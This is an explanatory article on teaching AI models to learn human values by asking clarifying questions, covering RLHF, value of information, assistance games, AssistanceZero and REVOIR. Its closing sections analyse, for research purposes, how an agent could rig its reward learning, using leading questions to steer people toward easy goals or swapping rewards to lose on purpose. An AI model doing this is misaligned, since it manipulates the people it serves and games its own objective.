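# Training AI Models to Ask Clarifying Questions as a Way of Learning Human Values

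## What it means to learn values by asking

Value learning means building an AI system that infers from evidence what people want or judge to be right, instead of giving it a fixed rule. The system can get some of that evidence through conversation, by asking people questions and learning from their answers. Researchers have trained language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to do this. The main uncertainty in their work is whether the answers make a model better at predicting and acting on what people value, or whether the questions only make it seem attentive.

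Suppose someone tells a model they enjoy reading about tennis and asks for some articles. Li, Tamkin and colleagues point out in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) that such a person might follow professional tennis or want to improve their own serve. The model can guess and send reports from the latest tournament, or it can ask whether the person plays. It can also send a mixed batch and adjust to the person's response. If they skip everything about tournaments, the next batch covers technique.

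Acting first makes sense when mistakes are easy to undo. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant that helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. They used an assistance game, a formal model in which a person and a machine share one goal that only the person knows at the start. In one example, the assistant builds the walls too tall and the player breaks a single block without saying anything. The assistant then works out the right height and breaks the other surplus blocks itself. Acting first would be a bad policy for a model that sends emails or deletes files.

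LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Value Learning* traces the idea of a machine that learns values to Daniel Dewey, who in 2011 proposed an agent that starts with many possible utility functions (rules that score outcomes) and gives each a probability based on what it has observed so far. Such an agent can learn by asking questions, because an answer can shift the probabilities. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) added a safety reason for asking. People who assemble training data will leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention, so a safe learner would have to notice what its data leave open and "query the operators about these ambiguities". He also warned that a system might ask about minor details first, such as wind patterns and differences in elevation, and reach important questions, such as whether happy-looking people need brains, only long after the programmers had lost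 interest.

Taylor et al. (2016), whose research agenda lists the identification of ambiguity first among its eight topics, use "overseers" for the people Soares calls operators. An overseer is the person whose answers should guide the model, and may be a user, a paid annotator or a developer. A clarifying question is a question the model asks before acting, to learn something about what that person wants. Elicitation is the wider activity of drawing out preferences or values through questions, cases or comparisons. Some linguists define clarification more narrowly. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) use "clarification" only for questions that clear up something already said ("do you mean...?") and call a request for further information a "follow-up". In much of the work on values, the questions are follow-ups in this sense.

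### What a question can be about

Some clarifying questions are about the facts of a case. Shaikh and colleagues note that when a client in mental-health support shows signs of risk, a professional asks clarifying questions to assess it, because a wrong assumption can lead to someone being hospitalized unnecessarily. The answers describe the client's condition, but not what the client thinks a good life or a fair decision would be.

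A question can also be about the details of a task. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The right answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The only thing the model needs to know about the person is which film they mean.

A question can also concern what the person values. Li and colleagues had a model interview people about when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. It asked, for instance, about someone who can afford the bread but finds the shop closed. A more direct approach is to ask people about the values themselves. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* describes a process in which people say where they think a value applies and which of two values is wiser in a given context. Their answers form a "moral graph" whose links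 record broad agreement. The tennis question falls somewhere between detail and value, as many real questions do.

Most research on clarifying questions concerns the details of tasks, and the categories researchers use reflect this. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) sorts ambiguous questions by whether they leave open the time, the identity of a person, the version of a work, the scope, the meaning of a word or the region. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), which tests clarification over several turns, has five broader types, from unclear wording to contradictory replies. It includes people's standards of judgement only as one example within one type ("subjective evaluative criteria").

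Success with details may not carry over to values. Tang and colleagues define a valid clarification of a question as a rewording with exactly one answer, which must be among the original question's correct answers. This works well for films, where the correct answers exist before anyone asks. But a person who has never thought about the closed shop may have no answer yet, and may make one up on the spot. People can also misdescribe their preferences, even quite technical ones. One participant in Li and colleagues' experiment wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and later accepted one that ended in ".edu".

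Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent learning values already has some, and that these can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the learning process. This is another way learning values differs from finding out which Jungle Book film someone has in mind.

### Where an answer can go

An answer may affect only the current conversation. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the questions and answers went into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it responds. The model itself did not change, so nothing carried over to the next user. A system can also save the answer in a profile ("plays tennis, skips tournament reports") and read it again when the same user returns.

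Third, developers can use the answers for training. They can fit a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score how good an output is, or adjust the language model directly. Only training changes what the model does for everyone, including people who never answered a question and might have answered it differently.

It therefore matters a great deal who answered and how carefully. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the choices developers face: how many annotators to use, whether they should represent the wider population, how to word the instructions, and whether to average out disagreement or preserve it. Developers differ widely on all of these, and their technical reports often don't give reasons. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether annotators' answers reflect real preferences at all, since people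 readily answer questions on which they have no real opinion, especially questions of value. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Careless answers do more harm in training data than in a chat, because they help set a standard for everybody rather than spoiling a single reply.

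### Why rating single replies discourages questions

The usual way for people's judgements to enter training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks it into three steps. Annotators judge a model's replies, by approving or rejecting them, ranking them or commenting on them. Developers train a reward model to generalise from those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that it produces replies the reward model scores highly. In a common version, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Diverging Preferences*, each reply gets a score *r*, and the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

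P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If three annotators in four prefer A, the formula puts A's score about 1.1 above B's.

The trouble for clarifying questions lies in what the annotator sees. Usually that is the conversation so far and some candidates for the next reply. A question earns its keep one turn later, in the answer it makes possible, and the annotator never gets to that turn. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that annotators therefore come to prefer complete but presumptuous answers. Their example is a query about "football". Imagine that six annotators in ten mean the American game and four mean soccer. A reply that assumes the American game looks complete and correct to six of them, while a reply that asks which game they mean has given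 them nothing yet. If the developers go by majority vote, as is standard, the guess wins, although the question would have served all ten a turn later. (Zhang, Knox and Choi's remedy is to rank replies by how simulated later turns come out.)

Annotators' other habits probably have the same effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists favoring long answers and favoring fluent but wrong ones among the common errors in preference data. Guidelines that define a helpful model as one that asks follow-up questions when necessary do not fix this, because annotators still have to judge from one side of the exchange whether a question is necessary.

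Zhang, Knox and Choi offer their explanation as speculation, and the evidence for it is suggestive. In a synthetic dataset of preferred and rejected replies, Shaikh and colleagues found questions in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. They then trained a small open model on those preferences and compared its replies with what human supporters had written at the same points in real conversations. The model's clarifications matched the humans' less as training continued. Training on example conversations alone had no such effect. Models that other researchers had trained on real human feedback also asked fewer questions and gave fewer acknowledgements, which suggests that the synthetic data were not the only cause. All of these models date from 2023.

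AI judges, which developers often use in place of human raters to compare models, seem to share the bias. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had a language model give replies to underspecified prompts a score out of ten. Replies that covered several readings averaged 8.48, while replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. They also checked a benchmark of real user requests and found six cases in which one model had asked for clarification; it lost five of them. Six cases are too few to prove much, and an answer that covers several readings may well be better when the readings are few and short.

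A model may recognise that a question is ambiguous and still not ask what the user means. Su and Cardie gave ten models questions with several possible readings. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models correctly said yes, often in 60 to 80% of cases, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When simply given the question, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time. Su and Cardie attribute this to training that rewards direct answers, but they compared finished models rather than training methods. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and included Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5. None of them is current.

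### Four ways to measure whether asking worked

The most direct measure of what a model learns by asking is how well it predicts held-out judgements, which are the person's decisions on cases the model has not seen. Li and colleagues had people talk with a model for five minutes, then had the person and the model judge the same new cases separately. For each case, the model estimated the probability that the person would say yes. Its score was the probability it had given to the person's actual answer, so an estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Comparing the model's average score before and after the conversation shows how much it learned from the person's answers.

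Prediction alone does not settle what the model will do. Soares observed that a system clever enough to work out what people intended need not act on it. So researchers also measure the quality of the final output, for instance by whether each person got the answer they were looking for. Against these gains stands the burden on the person, which studies count in turns, minutes, words typed or ratings of mental effort. Li and colleagues put prediction and burden into one formula. The best way of questioning is the one that minimises, on average over people,

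α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s)).

Here *s* is everything the person has told the model, *C(s)* is the effort it took them to say it, *f* is the decisions the person would make, *f̂(s)* is the model's predictions of them, and *A* is the average gap between the two. The weights α and β set how much effort a given gain in accuracy is worth.

That formula leaves out how people feel about the exchange, but many studies report whether they felt understood, were satisfied, and would trust the model again. These ratings are easy to collect, but they may not change in step with the other measures. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found in an experiment that questions made people feel better understood without significantly changing how useful they rated the replies.

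In an invented example, Marta asks a model to help divide her late father's belongings between herself and her two brothers. The model asks how she is coping, how many rooms there are to clear, and whether she would like a list or a letter to her brothers. She chooses a letter, and the model writes a considerate one proposing equal shares. On a seven-point scale, she gives the model six for understanding her, where without the questions she would have given it four. She then decides ten disputes the model has not seen, such as whether the brother who nursed their father should choose first and whether the one in debt should have the car. The model predicts six of her ten decisions correctly, as many as it could have from her opening message alone. The questions improved the letter and Marta's opinion of the model, but she had not said whether care, need or equality should count most. One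 question about the brother who nursed their father might have revealed more about her values than the other three combined.

The word "engagement" can obscure this difference. Different papers use it to mean how often a model asks, how long people keep talking, how much thought they put into their answers, or how well understood they feel. Apparent engagement, meaning signs of attentiveness without better knowledge of what the person wants, is easy to produce. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask more questions in emotional-support conversations, the share of its messages containing a follow-up rose from about 11% to 42%, compared with 28% for the human supporters. Its agreement with those supporters about when to ask remained poor.

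## When a question is worth asking

A question takes up the person's time, so before asking, a model needs some estimate of what the answer will be worth. Decision theorists worked out how to make one in the 1960s. They started from the observation that an answer has value only if it could change what the model does next. The value of information is the expected gain in the quality of the final action from having an answer, before subtracting the cost of asking:

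VoI(q) = E_answer[ max_a E(U(a) | answer) ] − max_a E(U(a)).

Here *q* is the question, *a* is an action, and *U(a)* is how good that action turns out to be for the person. To compute the first term, the model picks the best action for each possible answer and averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. The second term is the expected value of *U(a)* for the best action without asking. The question is worth asking when the difference is larger than the burden of asking it.

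Suppose that on a Wednesday someone tells an assistant to book a restaurant table for "next Friday". The assistant gives a probability of 0.6 to Friday of next week (reading A) and 0.4 to the Friday two days away (reading B). A table on the right day is worth 10 to the person, and a table on the wrong day is worth −5. Booking for reading A is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4 on average, and booking for reading B is worth 1, so an assistant that acts now should choose A. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, it always books the right day, which is worth 10, so the question is worth 10 − 4 = 6.

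If the person often mixes up dates and answers correctly only 80% of the time, the assistant still does best to follow the answer, but the expected value is only 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7. That is 3 more than the 4 it can get without asking, so the question is worth 3. At 60% reliability, following the answer also has an expected value of 4, so the question is worth nothing, however quickly the person replies.

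If asking has no drawbacks of its own, the value of information is never negative. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the standard proof. Averaged over all the answers the model might get, its updated beliefs equal its current ones, because otherwise it could predict which way the answer would move them and should have moved them already. So if the model commits to one action in advance, asking doesn't change how well it expects to do. If it can choose the best action after each answer, it expects to do at least as well. The proof assumes that the question changes only the model's beliefs, so it doesn't cover agents that can steer the answers. It also relies on the model's own beliefs about how people reply, so a model with mistaken beliefs can still do worse by asking.

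### Acting first and being corrected

The result changes if the person can correct a mistake. Suppose answering a question lowers the booking's value to the person by 1, and so does writing back "no, I meant this Friday", after which the assistant moves the booking. Asking first is then worth 10 − 1 = 9. Acting first is worth 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 9.6 on average, because the booking needs correcting four times in ten. With these probabilities, acting first is better as long as a correction lowers the value by less than two and a half times as much as a question does. If the restaurant keeps a deposit and a correction lowers the value by 5 in all, acting first is worth 8 on average and the assistant should ask.

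All this assumes that the person notices the mistake. If they catch only half of the wrong bookings in time, acting first brings 6.8, even if each correction subtracts only 1. They would have to catch about nine in ten for acting first to match asking. People usually find out that a table is booked for the wrong day, but someone who asks for a summary of a political dispute may never find out that it weighs the two sides in a way they would reject. Mistakes about values are probably harder to notice than mistakes about details, which is a reason to ask about values more often than a simple comparison of asking with correcting would suggest.

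### Information that changes nothing

Many systems choose questions by a different standard, information gain, which is the expected fall in the model's uncertainty:

IG(q) = H(b) − E_answer[ H(b | answer) ], where H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ).

The model's belief *b* gives a probability to each thing *θ* the person might want. Its entropy, *H(b)*, is zero when the model is certain and highest when all possibilities are equally likely. In the restaurant example, a reliable answer about the date removes 0.97 bits of uncertainty, slightly less than learning the result of a fair coin toss would.

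Suppose the assistant also doesn't know which of eight colleagues the dinner is for. Asking would remove 3 bits of uncertainty, three times as much as the earlier question, but the value of the information is zero because the assistant would book the same table whatever the answer. An assistant that maximised information gain would ask about the colleague first, and the person might well mistake this for thoughtfulness.

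Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. If the model's only reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to what the person actually wants, and asking carries no penalty, then the benefit of asking over acting is exactly the information gain. Maximising information gain therefore makes most sense when nobody knows yet which decisions the answer will inform. For example, the assistant doesn't need the colleague's name to book the table, but it will need the name if someone later asks it to order a cake.

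A model that considers only the current task will undervalue questions about a person's values in particular. Whether someone puts loyalty above fairness may not affect the letter they want today, but it may matter a good deal to a decision next year. In principle, the model could consider later tasks too, but it would have to guess what they will be. Developers who want answers for a profile or for training face this problem on a much larger scale than an assistant booking a table.

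### The assistance game

So far, the designer has told the assistant to compare asking with acting. In an assistance game, the assistant makes this comparison because of how the game distributes knowledge and rewards. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the version that most later work builds on. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older method in the title, infers what someone wants from what they do, assuming they pursue it more or less as well as possible. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher's retrospective on this period, describes a naive plan people had at the time, which was to infer a reward function from a large record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximise it.

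Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two faults in applying inverse reinforcement learning directly. First, a robot that watched people in the morning and adopted their goals would want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize the person's reward instead of adopting it as its own. Second, the method does not account for the person teaching or the robot asking questions. A person who simply makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. Someone who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are, and the robot might ask what an unfamiliar button does.

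Their game has two players, a human and a robot. At the start, chance draws the state of the world and a hidden goal θ. Only the human sees θ, though both players know how likely each goal was. On every turn both players act and see what the other did, and the world changes accordingly. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The best pair of strategies maximises

E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) ],

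the expected sum of rewards over time. Here *s* is the state of the world, *a^H* and *a^R* are the two players' actions, and *γ* is a discount factor of at most 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

The robot's reward depends on θ, which it cannot see, so it gains from learning whatever would improve its later actions, and the human gains from telling it. If asking is an available action, the robot will ask when the improvement is worth the delay. The reward therefore doesn't need a separate term for questions or learning. An assistant rewarded for every question would have a reason to ask about the colleague, but in the assistance game that question adds no reward unless the person enjoys being asked.

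Teaching arises in the same way, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with a small example. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the person and a paperclip 0.49. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would take this as a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. A learner will therefore misjudge a good teacher's preferences if it assumes the teacher simply does what they like best.

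Such games are hard to solve, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot needs to track only the state of the world and its own beliefs about θ. Their solution assumes that both players follow a strategy agreed in advance, which they admit is infeasible with real people. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed and dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. More recently, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gave the first algorithms proven to learn efficiently when the two players interact repeatedly, in a game where the assistant sees only what the person does.

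### Learning first or learning along the way

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire et al., 2020) compares assistance with the more common approach of learning a reward first and acting on it later. Basic RLHF takes that more common approach, and gives the language model no chance to ask the annotators what they meant.

In one of their examples, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is still at work and can't say which filling she wants. An assistive robot makes the crust, which every pie needs, and asks about the filling when she gets home. It asks how she wants spoiled ingredients thrown away only if it finds some. If she joins in with the cooking, it can learn her choice from the fruit she reaches for, without asking. A robot that had to finish learning before it started work would have to wait for her or guess, and it would have to ask about spoiled ingredients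 it might never find. A developer could reduce these problems by alternating short rounds of learning and acting. The robot would still choose its questions without regard to what it was doing, and would not take into account that some of its actions can also provide information.

Shah and colleagues also showed that fixing a description of how the human behaves turns the game into a planning problem for the assistant alone. This problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent plans while some facts are hidden from it. This makes assistance games much more practical, but the assistant's strategy is then the best one only for a human who behaves as described.

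### AssistanceZero, which learns by watching

Earlier researchers had tried assistance games with fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a Minecraft game with more than 10^400 possible goals, each a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. The player sees the goal house as a transparent overlay. The player and assistant together earn a point each time either one correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point for each mistake.

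Ordinary reinforcement learning did badly at this. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each point in the finished house and what the player will do next. It also suggests moves and estimates how promising the current position is. The assistant uses these predictions in a tree search, which simulates sequences of moves before choosing one. The search is adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go. With a simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the player's own placements and removals from 245 to 179.

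Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced human player. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness an average of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. Participants were impressed by how well AssistanceZero learned from corrections.

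The assistant cannot talk. It can only move, place or break a block, or do nothing, and it learns entirely by watching. When a player marks out the edge of a foundation, it digs out the rest. The closest it can come to asking a question is to place a block and see whether the player removes it. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train a language model in the same way. Its moves would be messages, and the hidden goals would be written task descriptions. A second language model would play the person, and a third would judge at the end whether the task was done. They did not build such a model, but they expect it would ask clarifying questions.

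AssistanceZero is good evidence that a system can infer a complicated goal from someone's behaviour and act on it. But the players could see the whole plan. Someone deciding how to divide their father's belongings has no plan to compare the result with, and may discover what they think only while deciding.

### REVOIR, which decides when to ask

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply the value of information to language models directly. Their method, REVOIR, requires no training. A typical request in their first test is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to the film of 1947, its remake of 1994 or one of several television versions. At each turn, the system takes these steps:

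1. A language model writes five guesses at what the person means and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Rescaled to add up to one, the scores serve as the model's beliefs.
2. The model writes five possible questions. For each question, it imagines a person with each of the five intents and writes the reply that person would give. After each reply it revises its beliefs, drafts a final answer, and scores the draft against its guesses.
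3. It averages those scores and subtracts the cost of the question and the reply. The best of the five results is the value of asking.
4. It drafts an answer on its present beliefs and scores that as well. If the person will be able to correct it, the model also imagines the correction and adds what it would expect to gain. The total is the value of acting.
5. It asks if the value of asking is higher, and otherwise it answers.

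In the test on ambiguous questions, messages were penalized for each word over a limit. The limit in the main runs was 100 words for the model and 50 for the user. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, replying based on the intended version of the question, and also scored the final answers between 0 and 1.

With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, REVOIR's scores ranged from 0.537 with about two questions to 0.553 with five or six. An otherwise identical system that maximised information gain asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.540. As in the example of the colleague's name, the extra questions made the model more certain without improving its answers. REVOIR's improvement over other approaches was modest at this model size. The same model scored 0.495 when it answered at once, and 0.619 when it saw the right answer and only had to put it in its own words. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues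 simply prompted it to reason and then either ask or answer, it scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions, about the same as REVOIR with that number. REVOIR's lead over such prompting was clearer with a larger Llama model and with GPT-5.4-mini.

REVOIR also adjusted when the user could correct a wrong answer, much as the restaurant example suggests it should. Under the tightest word limits, its average number of questions fell from 1.94 to 1.00, and its score rose to 0.564. At six of the seven limits tested, it needed fewer questions and corrections combined than the number of questions it had asked when corrections weren't possible. The system that maximised information gain asked about as many questions as before.

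The second test deals more directly with personal preferences. In a text-based household simulation, an assistant carries out tasks such as making an omelette for breakfast. The simulated user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, and the score is the share of these preferences that the result satisfies. The table gives the results for users whose profiles were available for training or as examples.

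| Approach | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 44.1% | 9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 22.2 |
| REVOIR, without examples | 51.5% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, with example users in its prompt | 58.8% | 2.1 |
| Told the preferences at the start | 65.5% | 0 |

With new users, REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of preferences when its prompt included the example users, while the fine-tuned model satisfied 42.9%. REVOIR did 13 to 15 points better than the fine-tuned model with about a fifth as many questions. The model that always asked questions asked ten times as many as REVOIR but satisfied fewer preferences than REVOIR did with examples. In this test at least, the number of questions was a poor measure of how well a model served the person.

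It is less clear how much of this is due to the rule for asking. REVOIR did best when it kept a separate probability for each preference. When it instead had to guess complete sets of preferences, without examples, it satisfied between 33% and 36%, no more than the same model did with ordinary prompting. A good rule for choosing questions evidently does not help much if the model poorly represents what it has learned.

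Ordinary reasoning did not produce the same behaviour. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the ambiguous questions at five levels of reasoning effort and prompted it to reason, then either ask a clarifying question or answer. Above the "low" setting it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar tendencies, although Haiku asked few questions at any setting. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer instead of checking whether they have enough information to give one. This fits Su and Cardie's finding that models often recognise an ambiguity and answer anyway. The three models Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested are their makers' smaller, cheaper ones, so the larger ones may behave differently.

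When Gemini used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers beat every method that could ask questions, because they covered several readings at once. For example, it listed four versions of the Santa story and who played him in each. The scoring did not penalise length. Covering several readings is sensible when the extra answers don't burden the reader. A list of four actors is quick to read, but four different ways to divide an inheritance would leave the person with most of the work still to do.

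### What rests on the model of the user

These calculations all depend on assumptions about how people behave. Suppose the restaurant assistant assumes that people always know which Friday they mean, when they are right only 80% of the time. It will value its question at 6 when the true value is 3. If asking carries a penalty of 4, the assistant will ask and end up with 3, when acting at once would have given it 4.

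In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot learned the most from a human when it expected the human to make some mistakes. It learned nothing when it assumed the human was acting at random, and it learned less when it expected flawless behavior, because many different goals would have led to the same flawless path. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated players as partners for training an assistant. The two that pursued the goal as efficiently as possible produced the worst assistants. Those two finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The best partners combined planning with imitation of real players. The recordings they imitated came from only five people, but the assistant trained this way later helped sixteen others.

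REVOIR relies on imagined people throughout, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues evaluated it only with simulated users. They made the simulated user different from the one REVOIR imagines. In a further test, they had the user brush off one question in five with replies such as "I don't remember exactly". REVOIR still gave the best answers when it had only one attempt, and it held up when they raised the share of such replies as high as 90%. The test did not include users who mislead the model by answering confidently but wrongly, or by making up a preference because a question seems to call for one.

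Nine people also checked the simulated user's verdicts by reading finished conversations and saying whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases overall, but in only 8 of the 18 cases where it had rejected the answer. Although some of those rejections were too strict, in six cases people missed that a satisfactory-looking answer conflicted with the user's intended meaning, even though they had that meaning in front of them. A system that acts first and relies on people to correct it may therefore get fewer corrections than expected.

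## How an agent can profit from asking the wrong question

The proof that a question never has negative value doesn't cover an agent that can steer the answers, for instance through its wording. Suppose an assistant helps many people who, like Marta, have to divide a parent's belongings, and developers score it on how well it meets the goal each person names. The assistant earns 10 for splitting everything equally, which is easy, and at most 4 for weighing who nursed the parent and who needs the money, which is hard. When it asks a neutral question, half the people choose equal shares. When it asks "You'd like to keep this simple and split everything equally, wouldn't you?", 80% do.

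The assistant expects a score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 from the neutral question and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 from the leading one. It therefore prefers the leading question, even though that question reveals no more about what people want. This can happen without any intention to deceive, as long as the assistant knows how people respond to wording and is scored on a goal that their answers determine.

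*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of this problem, which Armstrong had earlier called motivated value selection. The paper considers an agent that learns its reward function, the rule that will score it, while already acting to maximise that score. Basic RLHF separates learning the reward function from maximising it, but a system that keeps learning from its users while serving them does both at once.

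### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

For Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process is a rule that takes a complete history *h* of the agent's actions and observations and gives a probability to each possible reward function *R*. Before the agent does anything, one can calculate the average reward function it will end up with if it follows a policy *π*:

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R.

The process is unriggable if this average is the same under every policy, both at the start and from any later point, and riggable otherwise. The inheritance assistant's process is riggable because the assistant can move the average from an even mixture of the two goals to one that is 80% equal shares.

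A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. The correct reward function must then depend only on the environment *μ*, meaning facts that the agent can discover but not alter:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The agent's history appears on the right only in *P(μ | h)*, its beliefs about which environment it is in.

In the running example, a child asks a parent which career to follow. Banking is worth 10 and medicine is worth 1, and the first parent's answer decides the career. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, since either of them reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the career. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because each parent is equally likely to say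 "banker". The child can still influence it, since the choice of parent decides the outcome whenever they disagree.

An unriggable process can also go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's reward is for that side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The average stays the same, half for white and half for black, but the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

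Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. A weaker form of the converse also holds. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same average rewards, and so the same best behaviour, as some uninfluenceable process. This equivalence offers limited reassurance because the rewards in the uninfluenceable process can be strange. For the coin-toss parents, when both would say "banker", the matching reward is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

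They also show how much an agent may give up to steer its own learning. A policy sacrifices reward with certainty if some other policy does better by every reward function the agent might learn. The best policy never does this when the learning process is unriggable. A process is riggable exactly when some linear relabelling of its rewards would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career is right. A child who knows what each parent will say still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father.

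In a small simulated grid, the same kind of agent made several mistakes in choosing whether and whom to ask. It could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope, and each step reduced its score by 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues treated the mother's answer as correct. When the agent already knew she would say "banker", it still went to ask her, because only her actual answer could change its reward, and it scored 9.5 instead of 9.9. When both parents would say "doctor", it asked neither and took the money. It expected a score of 4.9 but got −0.1 under the correct goal. When the parents' answers were independent, it asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 but got 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer.

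### Treating the answer as evidence

The remedy is to make the goal a fact that the answers can reveal but not change. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can only try to find out what was written. If the reward is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. If the reward is what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing its own. More generally, a designer can choose a default policy and define the correct reward as whatever the learning process would have produced under that policy.

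Suppose half of the people want equal shares, the neutral question gets a truthful answer, and pursuing the wrong goal earns the assistant nothing. The neutral question still earns 7 on average. After the leading question, only five in eight of the people who say "equal shares" mean it, so believing them earns an average of 6.25. Believing those who resist the suggestion earns 4. The leading question earns 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.8 on average, so the assistant now does better by asking the neutral question. The difference of 1.2 comes from the three people in ten who wanted the harder division and got the easy one.

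The assistance game already has this property, since the person's goal is set at random before anyone moves. A robot in that game has no reason to ask leading questions, although it can still misread the answers if it misjudges the effect of its wording. Armstrong and colleagues also note that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, the process is almost certainly riggable, so the designers have to get it right in advance. They would even have to define "parent" and "asking a parent".

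A deeper difficulty is that asking may partly create the preference. Marta may never have considered whether nursing their father gives her brother a stronger claim, in which case her answer can't reveal a view she already held. The remedy still works formally, because what Marta would say to a particular neutral question is definite enough, even if she would form her view while answering. But the remedy works with any default policy, including one that always asks the leading question. An assistant with that default would have an uninfluenceable process and would still score 8.8. In the grid, the mother's answer was correct only because the default policy was to walk to her. The remedy moves the choice of question from the agent to the designer, who may have no neutral way to make it.

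### When the agent can change what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give up the assumption that there is one fixed preference to find. In their model, the person has a cognitive state *θ*, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge events. The agent's action *a* can change both the world *s* and the person:

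T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The same action may be good according to one *θ* and bad according to another. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the standards of every state the person could reach. Someone then has to decide which state's standards to use.

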